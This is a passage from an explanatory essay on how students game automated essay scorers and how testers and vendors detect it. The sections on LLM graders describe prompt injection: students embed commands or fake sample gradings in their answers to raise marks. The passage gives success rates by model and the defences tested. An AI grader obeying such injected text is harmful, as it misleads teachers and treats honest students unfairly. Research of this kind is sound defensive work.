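All of this depends on shortcuts wearing off, but knowledge of how an automated scorer behaves can last as long as real learning. A student who discovers in September that long introductions earn marks can use them until June. If a trick in the three-round example carried over completely, an hour spent learning it would earn 4.5 against 3 for study, and more rounds would widen the gap. Harris and colleagues also assume that an hour of study is as useful early in the course as late, and they count a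 mark next term as equal to a mark now, though many fifteen-year-olds don't plan that way.

### When students don't know the rule

In all these models the student knows the grading rule. Few students know what an automated scorer responds to, but Kleinberg and Raghavan doubt that this obscurity protects a school, because people can infer a rule from its decisions and secrecy favours insiders who know how the system works. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) shows that hiding a fixed rule stops being an advantage once the people being judged pool what they have learned about it, which students can do quickly in a group chat. The paper recommends randomness instead, and proves that the best randomised rule is never worse than the best fixed one. However, it treats every response to a rule as gaming, so it measures success by accurate classification and doesn't count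 any learning the rule might encourage.

Where uncertainty persists, it changes what students work on. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (Efthymiou, Podimata and colleagues, 2025) models people who have only a rough idea of how much each feature counts and want to be reasonably sure of passing. If they have full information and each extra bit of work on a feature is as hard as the last, they put all their effort into the one feature that raises their score most for the effort. With partial information, they may spread their effort over several features to reduce the risk of failing.

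They also derive a formula for how the effort is divided, for the case where doubts about one feature are unrelated to doubts about another and effort gets steadily more tiring:

effort on a feature ∝ expected importance / (k₁ + k₂ × uncertainty about its importance)

Uncertainty here means the variance of the student's beliefs, and k₁ and k₂ are positive constants. Suppose both constants are 1 and a student expects length and quality of argument to matter equally, with an importance of 1 each. She is fairly sure about length (variance 0.25) and has little idea how the scorer judges argument (variance 3). Effort on length is proportional to 1/1.25 = 0.8 and effort on argument to 1/4 = 0.25, so she puts about three times as much work into length as into argument.

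Students can usually see whether an essay is longer or has fewer spelling mistakes, but they usually can't tell whether a program will score their argument highly. If so, vagueness about scoring pushes them towards surface features even when the scorer gives argument its proper weight. This would also matter when deciding what to publish, since it helps the teacher to keep students unsure about tricks but harms learning to leave them unsure about the real criteria.

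### When gaming costs some students more

Students differ in how easily they can raise a score without learning. In *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018) study what happens when this is easier for one group than for another, using test preparation for the SAT, an American college entrance exam, as their example.

Suppose a college admits students on a single score, and students from richer and poorer families alike are ready for college if their true score is 60 or more. Admission is valuable enough that a student from a richer family will buy up to 20 extra points through test preparation. Each point costs a student from a poorer family twice as much, so their limit is 10. The college knows this but has to set one cut-off for everyone.

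A cut-off of 80 sorts the richer students perfectly, because only those with a true score of at least 60 can reach it. A cut-off of 70 does the same for the poorer students. At 75, the college admits a richer student with a true score of 55 and rejects a poorer one with 64. With any cut-off between 70 and 80, the only errors are admitting unqualified richer students and rejecting qualified poorer ones. A cut-off outside that range is worse for the college. Hu and colleagues prove that this pattern holds quite generally, including for scores with several components when costs are proportional to the points gained.

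Subsidising test preparation for the poorer group, the obvious remedy, can leave both groups worse off. Hu and colleagues find such cases, and the college example can produce one. Suppose the college most wants to avoid rejecting qualified students, so it sets the cut-off at 70. A subsidy then lets poorer students buy up to 15 points. The college can now raise the cut-off to 75 and still admit every qualified poorer student while keeping out some unqualified richer ones, so it gains, leaving aside the price of the subsidy. Before the subsidy, a poorer student with a true score of 65 needed five points, each priced at a tenth of the value of admission, so she spent half that value. Now she needs ten points at a fifteenth each, so she spends two thirds of it. Richer students also have to buy five more points, and some lose their places.

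This model assumes that preparation adds nothing to real ability, which is unfair to courses that also teach some mathematics. A subsidy looks much better when preparation does teach something. Cost can include time, information and how hard the expense is to bear, as well as money. With an automated essay scorer, the low-cost group might be students who pay for a better chatbot or have free evenings to resubmit drafts. Students who find cheating distasteful are also in the high-cost group, so a cut-off set to account for widespread gaming penalises honest students.

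Learners' choices also depend on how far they are from the cut-off. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models people as choosing between improving and gaming according to how much effort each takes and how well it works. When improvement takes moderate effort, it is worthwhile for people near the cut-off but not for those far below it. Moving the cut-off changes who chooses which option, but the overall pattern depends on how much effort the options take and how well they work. A school that raises its pass mark to encourage study may therefore just change which students find studying worthwhile.

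### Mixed classes, mistakes and students who care

Kleinberg and Raghavan design a rule for one student, or for a class in which everyone is alike, and leave mixed classes for later work. In the earlier classroom, an hour of study adds 0.6 to the test and 0.7 to homework. Suppose Ana can add 1.6 to her homework with an hour of copying, or 1 to her test with an hour of cheating, and that these two numbers are reversed for Ben. The condition for study holds for both of them, but Ana will study only if the test weight is between 0.60 and 0.64, and Ben only if it is between 0.33 and 0.41. No single weight gets both to study, so a teacher who sets one weight for a class of thirty that includes students like these can at best choose which of them will study.

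The models also assume that students calculate perfectly. Kleinberg and Raghavan list this as a limitation, as do Harris and colleagues. A student may overestimate how much time copying saves, or never notice a shortcut that would help. The predictions are best read as describing which kinds of effort the scorer encourages, and can be compared with what students do once it is running.

Some students also like the subject or want to be good at it. Adding a bonus, in grade points, to each hour of study is an easy way to include them. When copying is three times as productive, no weights will make a purely grade-driven student study, but good weights reduce how much an interested student gives up by being honest. With a test weight of 0.75, cheating and copying each earn 0.75 an hour and study earns 0.625, so anyone who values an hour's learning at more than 0.125 will study. With equal weights,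 copying earns 1.5 and study 0.65, so the student would have to value learning almost seven times as much.

This treats a student's interest in the subject as fixed, but the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that scores can change it. His *Value Capture* (2024) describes people whose values are rich, subtle or still forming, in a setting that offers a simple, usually numerical version of those values. Value capture happens when the simple version, unmodified, comes to dominate their decisions. In an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), he gives the example of someone who goes to school out of love for education and becomes obsessed with their grade point average.

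Nguyen distinguishes this from ordinary incentives. His main example is the US News magazine ranking of American law schools, which the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied. Many schools gave up distinctive missions, such as serving poor communities nearby, because falling in the rankings cost them donations and applicants. Administrators could do that without changing their own values, so the effort model describes them well. Most prospective students, however, seemed to care about the ranking itself. They assumed that the aim was to get into the "best" school, and relied on the list to decide which one that was. Before the rankings existed, choosing a school often made applicants think about what kind of lawyer they wanted to be.

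A subtler version, which he calls application capture, seems the most likely in a writing class. A student still says, sincerely, that she wants to write well, but she judges her drafts by their scores and keeps the revisions that raised them. By contrast, someone who uses a score as a tool will sometimes ask whether following it is improving the writing, and will drop it if not.

If this happens to students, a prediction made when the scorer is introduced will be too optimistic a year later. A student who valued an hour's learning at 0.2 in September may value it at 0.05 by June, so weights that once kept her studying may no longer do so. Removing the consequences may not help. Nguyen cites the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry on the United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life. Governments worked hard to climb it even though no reward depended on their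 position and the committee that published it had warned that the ranking was a gross oversimplification.

The evidence here comes from law school applicants and governments, whose situations are rather different from that of a pupil using a writing program. Nguyen also acknowledges that clear scores motivate people, and that some knowingly adopt them for that reason. A pupil who hated writing and now revises eagerly to beat last week's mark may well be better off, until nothing she still needs to learn would raise her score.

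## Test the scorer with answers designed to mislead it

The effort models predict that students will use a shortcut if it raises the mark for little enough effort. A tester can find out which shortcuts work on an automated scorer before any student does by submitting challenge responses, which are answers written or altered to test whether they mislead it. The method is the same as making controlled edits to find out what raises a score, except that the tester picks changes that a student looking for easy marks might make.

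### How to run the test

A tester first runs the scorer on a few hundred real answers from across the range of marks, then alters every answer in one way that shouldn't earn a higher mark, such as repeating the text or adding a sentence that restates the question. The tester scores the altered versions and compares each with its original, so that differences in ability between students don't obscure the effect of the change.

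An LLM grader may give the same answer different marks on different runs, so it helps to score the unaltered answers twice. If a tenth of the marks go up on the second scoring, a trick that raises a tenth of them probably had no effect.

The main result is the average shift in marks. Half a mark is a larger shift on a five-point scale than on a hundred-point one, so testers usually also report an effect size called Cohen's d, which divides the average shift by the standard deviation of the marks. If marks have a standard deviation of 1.2 and a trick raises them by 0.3 on average, d is 0.25. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. When answers are paired, testers can instead divide by the standard deviation of the shifts. If that is 0.5, the same trick has a d of 0.6. Two vendors' figures can't be compared without knowing which version of d each one used.

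Higgins and Heilman (2014), in *Managing What We Can Measure*, set out a way to measure how susceptible a scorer is to gaming, and ETS holds a patent on the method. In its simplest form the measure is the average shift:

susceptibility = average mark after the alteration − average mark before it

Students can combine tricks, so a fuller test tries every combination and reports the largest average rise in marks. The patent *Systems and methods for evaluating susceptibility of automated scoring engines* (Higgins, Bejar and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with three scoring programs and ten questions. The testers repeated each answer up to two extra times, added 0, 15 or 30 words from the question, and added academic-sounding words in six amounts from 0 to 30. This produced 3 × 3 × 6 = 54 versions of each answer, including the unaltered one. On four of the ten questions, the best combination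 raised one program's marks by more than a point on average. Repeating the answer twice raised that program's marks by only 0.18, so a tester who tried repetition alone would have missed most of the weakness.

The largest of 54 results is partly luck, so the winning combination needs a second test on fresh answers. There is also no obvious way to skip the testing. Higgins and Heilman tried the same kinds of trick on three open-source programs that score short answers. According to the summary in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018), the programs varied greatly in how easily they were fooled, and nobody could have estimated this from their design alone.

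### The people ETS invited to trick e-rater

In an early test of this kind, *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) gave volunteers a description of how ETS's scorer worked, including the cue words it looked for, and asked them to fool it. They asked each volunteer to write two essays on each of two exam questions, one that would score higher than it deserved and one that would score lower, and to explain why. The 27 participants included students, linguistics professors and ETS's own assessment specialists. Two trained readers marked the essays on the GRE's six-point scale without knowing what each writer had intended.

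*The Research Foundation for the GRE revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014), a collection of ETS research, gives the results for all 63 essays. Of 30 essays meant to score too high, 26 did, and e-rater scored 20 of those at least a point above the readers' average. Only 10 of 24 attempts to make e-rater score too low worked. E-rater came within a point of a human reader on about 65% of the essays, compared with 93% in a companion study where prospective graduate students wrote essays in earnest. Agreement rates from ordinary essays are therefore a poor guide to how a scorer will perform when someone is trying to beat it.

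The most successful trick was to repeat the same paragraphs several times, sometimes rewording the first sentence. Other writers rambled or argued badly while using relevant vocabulary and complex sentences. According to *Machine Scoring Fails the Test*, a 2013 position statement from the National Council of Teachers of English, some essays that got e-rater's top mark and very low human marks used key phrases from the question but merely agreed with it, when the task was to analyse it. Essays that e-rater scored too low had subtle transitions between ideas or frequent literary allusions. These low scores deserve as much attention as the inflated ones, since they give students a reason to stop writing that way.

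ETS responded by adding flags for repetition, which send such essays to human readers, and began using e-rater on live GRE essays in 2008.

### BABEL and its detector

In 2014 Les Perelman and three undergraduates built BABEL, a generator that turns one to three keywords into grammatical but meaningless paragraphs full of rare words. One of its sentences is "Why is holiday so boisterous to gluttony?" The group met once a week and finished it in four weeks. Perelman (2020) reports in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* that four different scoring programs gave its essays high marks.

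Perelman then paid to submit 38 BABEL essays to ETS's practice site for the GRE. All of them scored at least 4 out of 6, and 16 scored 6. Fourteen of those 16 were between 950 and 999 words long, close to the site's limit, a length he reached by shuffling together the paragraphs of two separate essays. These essays have no originals to compare them with, so this kind of test can't measure an average shift in score. The scores can still be judged directly, because nonsense should get the lowest available mark.

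Cahill and colleagues, two of whom worked at ETS, then generated 106,239 BABEL essays on 100 exam questions. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5. A 2016 version gave somewhat lower marks on three of the five writing tasks, but those marks were still much higher than the essays deserved.

To catch them, Cahill and colleagues trained a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, on the features e-rater already computes. Because e-rater adds up weighted features, very rare vocabulary earns an essay more credit. The classifier combines the votes of many decision trees, so it could learn that students never use vocabulary that rare. It separated 21,851 BABEL essays from 19,409 real ones without error. Among 434,656 other essays from real exams, it flagged only 76 according to the paper's summary, or 90 according to its table. Human readers had given all but one of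 the flagged essays the lowest mark or judged them impossible to score.

Perfect detection is less impressive than it sounds, because the classifier was trained and tested on essays from the same generator. Cahill and colleagues acknowledge that an essay mixing nonsense with reasonable text would be harder to spot. The detector also doesn't change which kinds of writing e-rater scores highly.

ETS's main reply to BABEL, which Cahill and colleagues repeat, is that students are unlikely to write such text in an exam. Perelman agrees, and calls the detector a solution to a problem that doesn't exist. He built BABEL to show that e-rater rewards length and rare words regardless of meaning, and he argues that students can learn to add both. The evidence that rare words raise marks is modest so far. ETS researchers replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms, and e-rater's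 mark stayed the same for 80% to 90% of the essays. Perelman objects that 5% is only ten words in a 200-word essay. Replacing 20% or 30% of the words would have been a more informative test.

ETS's reply also applies only to supervised exams. A pupil doing homework on a writing program can use a web browser, and Perelman alleged in his 2015 email that pupils were already using BABEL or something similar.

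How much a trick helps a student also depends on how the machine's mark is used. Wendler and Bridgeman describe a GRE procedure in which e-rater only checked the human reader's mark. If the two disagreed, a second person read the essay, so a student gained nothing by fooling e-rater. Perelman quotes a later ETS web page that says the final score is the average of the human and machine marks when they closely agree. Under that rule, a trick that raises the machine's mark raises the final score by half as much, unless the rise is large enough to bring in a second reader.

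### A scorer built on a language model

Repetition, the most effective trick in 2001, failed against a newer scorer from Acuity Insights, a Canadian testing company. Walsh and Ivan (2026) tested the scorer in March 2026 in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* Both work for the company and helped build the scorer. They also chose the tricks, and an outsider might have chosen ones more likely to fool it.

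The scorer marks a situational judgement test. Students read or watch a scenario, such as two friends clashing over a group project, and write what they would do. The test assesses skills like collaboration and problem-solving, so spelling and style aren't supposed to count. Language models from the GPT-5 family first check each answer for specific features, such as a suggested way of resolving the conflict. A regression then weights these features to produce a mark from 1 to 5. Acuity developed the system on 26,571 answers that trained people had marked.

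Walsh and Ivan took 545 answers by 318 students to 30 questions, choosing them to cover the whole range of marks. They altered all 545 answers, which averaged 54 words, in each of the ways below and rescored them.

| Alteration | Average mark | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.11 | – |
| Answer duplicated | 2.82 | −0.24 |
| Sentence added naming the skill the question tests | 3.09 | −0.01 |
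| Scenario restated | 3.12 | 0.01 |
| Stock phrase added | 3.28 | 0.16 |
| 30% of characters altered | 2.98 | −0.11 |
| 35% of characters altered | 2.80 | −0.25 |
| 50% of characters altered | 1.70 | −1.28 |
| Rewritten in the simplest language | 2.89 | −0.19 |
| Rewritten in the most complex language | 3.22 | 0.10 |
| Moved to another question on the same skill | 2.38 | −0.62 |
| Moved to a question on a different skill | 1.69 | −1.33 |

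The published averages and standard deviations fit the version of d that divides by the spread of the marks.

Padding did not raise marks. Restating the scenario made answers 77% longer without changing the average mark, and duplicating the answer lowered it by 0.29 points. By contrast, Walsh and Ivan cite a 2025 study by Ravindran and Choi in which duplication raised marks from an older scorer, a type of neural network called a transformer, by 0.93 points on a 1–6 scale. A plausible explanation is that repeating a compromise earns no extra marks from a system that checks whether the answer suggests one. But the two studies also used different tasks and scales, so the difference may not be due entirely to the language model.

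Spelling errors had little effect on marks until about 35% of the characters were wrong, at which point people can barely read the text. Walsh and Ivan inserted the errors at random, which is harsher than real misspelling. Vocabulary and sentence length also had small effects. One answer kept its mark of 4.6 when rewritten from about a twelfth-grade reading level to a second-grade one. Across the widest range they tried, from about third grade to thirteenth, the average mark differed by a third of a point. The simplest versions were also about twelve words shorter than the originals and may have lost some content.

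The stock phrase was the only padding that raised marks, by 0.17 points on average. It was a single sentence promising to be respectful and non-judgmental, the kind test-takers often memorise. Weak students probably gained more than the average. Answers already near 5 have little room to rise, and the standard deviation of the marks fell from 1.17 to 1.02 when the phrase was added, as it would if low-scoring answers had gained the most. Walsh and Ivan tried only one such phrase and recommend testing others, alone and in combination. It is debatable whether the phrase is a trick, since being respectful is arguably part of a good answer.

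Walsh and Ivan regard the marks for off-topic answers as a success. That is mostly true for answers moved to a question on a different skill, although 65% of them still scored above the minimum. But answers moved to another question on the same skill lost only 0.73 points on average. A student who memorised one strong answer about collaboration and wrote it under every collaboration question would keep much of its score, which seems a bigger weakness than the stock phrase.

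### Instructions hidden in answers

None of Walsh and Ivan's alterations included text addressed to the language model. An LLM grader receives both its marking instructions and the student's answer as text, so it can mistake part of the answer for an instruction. A student can exploit this by writing a sentence meant for the grader, which security researchers call prompt injection. Older scorers that count features aren't vulnerable to this, because nothing in an essay can change their weights.

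In *Important** You should give me full credits!* (June 2026), Li, Filippov and colleagues tested misleading answers on five graders: GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used 30 questions in artificial intelligence, chemistry, earth science and essay writing, with 100 real student answers to each. They assumed a student who can't see the rubric or the grader's instructions and adds the same text to every answer. The added texts were commands written by people, commands that another model had refined using the marks as feedback, or imitations of the sample gradings that teachers often supply to a grader.

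On average, marks rose in 56.9% of attempts. Llama gave a higher mark every time for the handwritten commands. Claude did so in fewer than 10% of attempts with either kind of command, but was much more vulnerable to the imitation gradings. An earlier study, *GradingAttack* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), also found small open models easy to manipulate.

The 56.9% probably includes some noise, because Li, Filippov and colleagues counted any rise, however small, as a success. With the machine-refined commands, GPT-5-mini's marks rose in between a fifth and a third of attempts, yet in some subjects the average gain was too small to distinguish from zero. Scoring the unaltered answers twice would have shown how often marks rise when the answer hasn't changed.

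They also tried two defences. One was a warning in the grader's own instructions. It changed the marks of honest answers by less than 1%, but in most of the graders other than Claude, attacks still succeeded more than 30% of the time. The warning's position seemed to matter. In Qwen3-4B, a warning before the student's answer, telling the model to treat what follows as material to mark, reduced the attention the model paid to a hidden command by 54.5%, compared with 28% to 32% for warnings after the answer.

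The other defence, a separate model that screens answers before they reach the grader, worked better. The best screening model, PIGuard, caught 94% of the handwritten commands, 88% of the refined ones and 78% of the imitation gradings. Even with PIGuard, the imitation gradings still raised marks in 15% to 23% of attempts, depending on the grader. Another screening model did as well as PIGuard on the handwritten commands but caught under 7% of the other two kinds, so a vendor's claim to have a filter means little without results for several kinds of attack.

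Screening can also flag honest students. PIGuard's published figures imply that it wrongly flags about 0.4% of ordinary answers. If five students in a thousand hid a command in their answers, PIGuard would catch nearly all of them, but it would also flag about four students who did nothing wrong. So a person should read every flagged answer before anyone mentions cheating.

### From possible tricks to common ones

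A challenge test covers only the tricks its testers thought of. The 2001 volunteers worked from a description of e-rater, and Walsh and Ivan knew their own system. Students have only their marks and each other's advice, so they may miss a weakness that the testers found easily or find one that no tester considered.

The average shift can also mislead when students can resubmit. Suppose a trick raises a third of answers by one point, lowers a third by one point and leaves the rest unchanged. The average shift is zero, but a student who sees the new mark and can go back to the old draft gains a third of a point on average and loses only time.

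The bigger gap is that the damage from a trick depends on how many students use it, and testing with altered answers only measures how much it raises a score. If one student in a hundred uses a trick that adds a full point, the class average goes up by 0.01. If half the class memorises a phrase that adds 0.17 points, the average goes up by 0.085, more than eight times as much. Finding out how many students use a trick requires looking at what they hand in once the marks count, including the memorised templates that some coaching schools supply.

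## Watch what learners do under a live scorer

Students behave differently when the marks are real. In *Gaming the System*, a look back at his research on how students misuse tutoring software, Ryan Baker recalls a colleague who saw no point in studying the problem because students in her laboratory stopped gaming her program when she told them to. In classrooms, Baker writes, students told to stop typically start again as soon as the teacher walks away.

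Most scoring systems keep records that a teacher or administrator can search. The most useful records include every attempt with its time and mark, because a final draft shows little about how the student got there. Each sign in the table can have an innocent explanation, so it justifies reading the answers but not accusing anyone.

| Sign | How to find it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Resubmission without edits | Look for identical text with several marks, of which the student kept the highest | The page failed to load |
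| A big jump after a tiny edit | List revisions of under 20 words that raised the mark by a full point | The student added the one missing fact |
| Keyword lists | Look for strings of nouns without verbs, or text copied from the question | The student ran out of time and left notes |
| Text shared across candidates | Look for long runs of words that several answers share but the question and set reading don't contain | The teacher taught the phrase |
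| Paired accounts | Look for one account that views the answers shortly before another submits them | Two siblings share a computer |
| Marks that rise while other work doesn't | Compare machine marks with supervised or teacher-marked work by the same students | The other work covers a harder topic |

Paired accounts, where a learner collects the right answers with one account and takes the test with another, matter mostly in online courses that anyone can join. Darrow reported in *Cheater, cheater, MOOC beater* (2015) that researchers at MIT and Harvard found learners doing this on edX, a platform for online university courses.

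The table doesn't include a high submission count because it can just mean practice. Zhang, Burte and colleagues (2025), in *Auto-grader Feedback Utilization and Its Impacts*, studied the logs of 199 students learning Python at five American community colleges. A program tested their code within seconds, and they could submit as often as they liked before the deadline. They averaged 66 submissions over five projects and never opened 28% of the feedback pages. When a submission fell short of full marks, the next one scored higher 38% of the time if the student had opened the feedback and 34% of the time if not. The gap is small, and students who open feedback may be more careful anyway. But plenty of students improved their code without opening the feedback, presumably because they had found the bug themselves. A rising mark is better evidence of improvement here than it is for an essay, since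 code that passes its tests usually does at least part of what the task asked for.

### Keyword lists at Edgenuity

The American company Edgenuity supplied online courses to more than 20,000 schools in 2020 and marked some short written answers by computer. That autumn Lazare Simmons, a 12-year-old in Los Angeles, got 50% on his first history assignment. According to Fox Business' *Students outwit remote-learning algorithm to boost grades*, the mark appeared less than a second after he submitted his answers, and his mother, Dana Simmons, realised that no teacher had read them. She spent a few days comparing his work with the correct answers shown at the end of each assignment, and concluded that the program gave marks for particular words.

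Techdirt's *Students, Parents Figure Out School Is Using AI To Grade Exams* quotes an example from The Verge, which broke the story. A student named Lazare started answering questions with two long sentences followed by a list of words. For a question about how Constantinople's location helped the Byzantine empire, the list included wealth, caravan, ship, India and China. He got full marks on every assignment after he started doing this.

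According to the company's website, as quoted in The Independent's *Students uncover method to manipulate AI grading algorithm*, an answer to a question marked by keyword would earn 0% if it included none of the keywords and 100% if it included at least one. On other questions, the score was a percentage that depended on the number of keywords included. Two students at other high schools used an even easier method and pasted the question into the answer box. One said that this had earned full credit "pretty much every time" for a whole semester.

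Teachers could read the answers and override the marks, but students told reporters they saw little sign that teachers did. Edgenuity replied that its algorithm was not meant to "supplant" marking by teachers, according to the education blog Curmudgucation (2020). The blog rejected the usual defence that such answers aren't written in good faith, arguing that a program that can't make a good-faith effort to read teaches students that writing in good faith is pointless.

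Lazare's marks doubled within days, which would have looked like success to anyone who saw only the marks. Reading a single answer would have been enough to spot the word list. The rule was also unfair to pupils who never tried to beat it. Someone who explained the point correctly in their own words, as most history teachers ask, could get zero if none of those words were on the list.

The reports come from a few families who spoke to the press, so they show that the trick worked in several schools but not how many pupils used it. Privacy International's *Students and parents learn to game Edgenuity algorithmic grading system* notes that short answers were only a small part of pupils' assigned work. There is even less evidence about learning. Dana Simmons, a history professor, said her son had gone from an F to an A+ "without learning a thing". That may be a little harsh, since he usually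 took his keywords from the article or video the question was based on and must at least have skimmed it. She also said that he got the A+ because his parents have graduate degrees and an interest in technology, and would otherwise still be getting Fs. The models of college admissions likewise assume that gaming is easier for some students than for others.

### Eighty tries at a GPT-4 grader

*Large Language Model as an Assignment Evaluator* (Chiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a spring 2024 introductory course on generative AI at National Taiwan University, where 1,028 students could use the GPT-4 grader that marked six of their ten assignments. About 80% of the students came from electrical engineering and computer science, and most of the rest from the liberal arts. Students pasted their work into the grader, read its evaluation and submitted the evaluation they liked best. A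 free daily allowance gave them about 80 tries over a two-week assignment.

The teaching team chose this unusual arrangement because the grader's marks varied from run to run. An official mark would sometimes have been lower than the one a student had already seen, and the team would not have had time to handle the complaints from a class of that size.

Of the 838 students who agreed to share their answers to an end-of-course survey, about 47% said they had tried to manipulate the grader into giving a higher mark on at least one assignment. The rate was 51% among engineering and computer science students and 27% among liberal arts students. On the second assignment, an essay, 44% of all the students tried. Some told the grader what mark to give, and others slipped in new criteria or an extra task that they were sure to pass.

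Chiang and colleagues ran several of these submissions through the grader 20 times each. One got 94 out of 10 every time. Another averaged 3.6 with a standard deviation of 4.8, which is what a trick would produce if it earned 10 on 36% of runs and 0 on the rest. Such a trick is unreliable for a student with one attempt, but with five attempts the chance of at least one 10 is 1 − 0.64⁵, or 89%.

Students could get a higher mark without any trick, by having the same work graded again. In a free-text question about problems with the grader, about 150 students pointed out that the same submission could get different marks, and that regenerating the evaluation would eventually bring a higher one. One compared it to "spinning a slot machine". Suppose an essay deserves 7 out of 10 and the grader's marks follow a bell curve around 7 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The best of ten tries will average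 about 7.8 and the best of 80 about 8.2, compared with 7 for a single try.

The records of this course would have been hard to interpret, though. More than half the students had at some point received an evaluation in the wrong format, so the software couldn't extract a mark and they had to run the grader again on the same text. An unedited resubmission could therefore be a necessary rerun or fishing for a higher mark, and only the sequence of marks would show which. A student who had a readable mark of 7 and resubmitted the same text until the grader gave an 8 was fishing.

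Some students did revise their work as the grader suggested, but received much the same comments or no higher mark. About a fifth of those surveyed had seen marks they thought too low for the grader's own criteria. In one assignment, students trained a language model to write Tang poems, a classical Chinese form, and the grader sometimes misjudged the poems' rhythm and form and marked them down. In the terms of the effort models, an hour of honest revision sometimes added nothing to the score, which makes a shortcut more attractive even to a student who would rather not use one.

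After the second assignment, the team had GPT-4 reread the submissions and look for manipulation. It flagged about 44% of the students, the same share that admitted to it in the survey. The match is reassuring, but the two groups may not have been the same students. The team didn't change any marks, because it had never told students about the second check. The team then rewrote the grader's instructions to resist the tricks it had seen, but after the last of the six assignments, students reported that the grader was still easy to fool.

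The 47% figure probably overstates what would happen in most courses. The team didn't ban manipulation, because it thought the weakness was worth understanding in a course on generative AI, and students had agreed to machine grading by enrolling. The liberal arts figure may be more typical of an ordinary class, although those students had also chosen a course on AI. Some newer graders resist plain commands much better than GPT-4 did then, but many more students now know how chatbots work than in early 2024.

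The study doesn't measure how much the students learned. Working out how to mislead a language model was arguably part of this course's subject, but a history student who did the same would have learned something about language models and no history.

### Memorised templates in Pearson's English test

The stakes are far higher in PTE Academic, Pearson's English test, whose scores can decide whether someone gets a university place or permanent residency in Australia. Candidates write an essay of 200 to 300 words on a question they haven't seen. There are too many possible questions to memorise an essay for each, so many candidates memorise a template, an essay with gaps for the topic. *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (Samant, Becker and colleagues, 2025) explains that forums, influencers and test-preparation companies promote templates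 as a sure way to a high score. The templates are full of advanced vocabulary, linking phrases and varied sentences, with few grammatical errors, so a candidate who adds a few words about the topic can hand in prose well above their own level.

Templates exist for speaking tasks too. Hughes and Clesham (2024), in *Maintaining test integrity through integration of human judgement and AI systems*, a Pearson white paper, quote one for a task that gives candidates 40 seconds to describe a picture. The template consists mostly of naming three colours and three numbers, which some candidates choose before they have seen the picture. They add that the resulting descriptions don't score especially well.

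Candidates also prepare according to false beliefs about how the scorer works. Some coaches tell them to repeat only part of a sentence when the task asks for all of it, reasoning that a full answer offers more chances to make mistakes. Others tell them to keep talking until the time runs out, even if they have to repeat themselves. Some candidates imitate a British accent, or speak robotically or unnaturally fast, because they have heard that this earns higher scores. Hughes and Clesham call this advice ill-founded but point out that it affects how people prepare whether or not it raises scores. Candidates may therefore still be practising to exploit a weakness years after the company has removed it from its scorer.

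A 2020 Pearson-funded study by Knoch and colleagues supports this. It followed people who took the test more than once. Hughes and Clesham quote its conclusion that Australia's strict residency requirements encourage learners to adopt "whatever strategy they perceive to be effective", whether or not it helps their English. They also quote Anthony Green, who writes on washback. He argued in 2013 that when a test controls people's life chances, its format and content may make little difference to this behaviour. If Green is right, replacing the essay with a cleverer task would help only until candidates worked out how to prepare for it.

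From its launch in 2009, the test gave zero to answers that were off-topic, too short or unintelligible. Better templates got past this check because, once test takers filled in the gaps, they read like relevant essays. In 2022 Pearson added programs that compare each answer with a store of known templates and calculate a gaming score from 0 to 1. Answers with a gaming score above a set threshold automatically got zero.

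Samant and colleagues describe a detector for heavily templated essays. It compares short stretches of each answer with the question and with pieces of known templates. Then it counts the words that don't closely match either, which the candidate presumably wrote, and a classifier uses these counts to decide whether the answer relies heavily on a template. Because the detector matches pieces instead of whole templates, it also catches candidates who combine parts of several. Human readers had judged 55 of 106 test answers to be heavily templated. The detector caught 32 of those (58%) and flagged none of the other 51. The essays it missed included some with less template text and some based on templates that weren't in its collection.

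The detector flagged none of the 51 honest essays, but that sample is too small to rule out false positives. A detector that wrongly flagged 5% of honest essays would still have about a 7% chance of flagging none of the 51. Pearson had done a larger check before the 2022 launch, when two readers independently judged 2,000 randomly chosen essays. They agreed on 1,530, and among those the detector flagged 16 that both readers had passed. Pearson then reread the 16, found a lot of template text in each, and concluded that none was a real error. This is plausible, because readers can't recognise a template they have never seen. But Pearson was judging its own detector, and it left out the 470 essays on which the readers disagreed, where honest candidates were probably most at risk of being wrongly flagged.

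Human readers find it hard to spot templated writing. In a separate exercise, two readings of 4,000 essays agreed 77% of the time on whether an essay contained any templating. Samant and colleagues explain that readers tend to give a candidate the benefit of the doubt the first time they see a template, and recognise it only after several near-identical essays. A teacher with 30 essays might never see a second copy, so shared text is easier to find by comparing answers across classes and years.

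After Pearson released its first template detector, the share of answers it flagged fell steadily, either because candidates had given up templates or because they had found new ones. Samant and colleagues found new templates when they read recent answers and followed social media, where people were saying that "the algorithm had changed". Detection rose after each later release, then declined as advice to candidates changed. Samant and colleagues' chart omits the percentages and dates, so outsiders can't tell how fast this happens.

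An invented example shows why the decline matters. Suppose a template would raise a candidate's essay mark from 40 to 60, and a caught candidate gets zero. If the detector catches 58% of templates, using one yields an average mark of 0.42 × 60, or about 25, so the candidate does better with an honest 40. If the detector catches less than a third, using a template gives the higher average mark, so the detector needs updating before its catch rate drops that far. A school that installs a filter and sees fewer flags each month should read a sample of the answers that passed before concluding that students have stopped using templates.

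The advice to candidates has also improved. Samant and colleagues report that online videos increasingly tell viewers that a template alone won't earn a high score, and advise them to write about the actual question, fill the gaps with more than single words and avoid errors in the text they add. Following this advice takes some English, so detection may have made the test's washback more useful. The evidence is the impression of current and former Pearson employees, and neither paper compares candidates' English before and after the change. In 2024, Pearson decided that detection alone wasn't enough for two speaking tasks. Human raters now score the content of those answers too. They see a note from the detector on how much evidence of gaming it found, and a senior rater settles any disagreement.

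### Gaming in tutoring software

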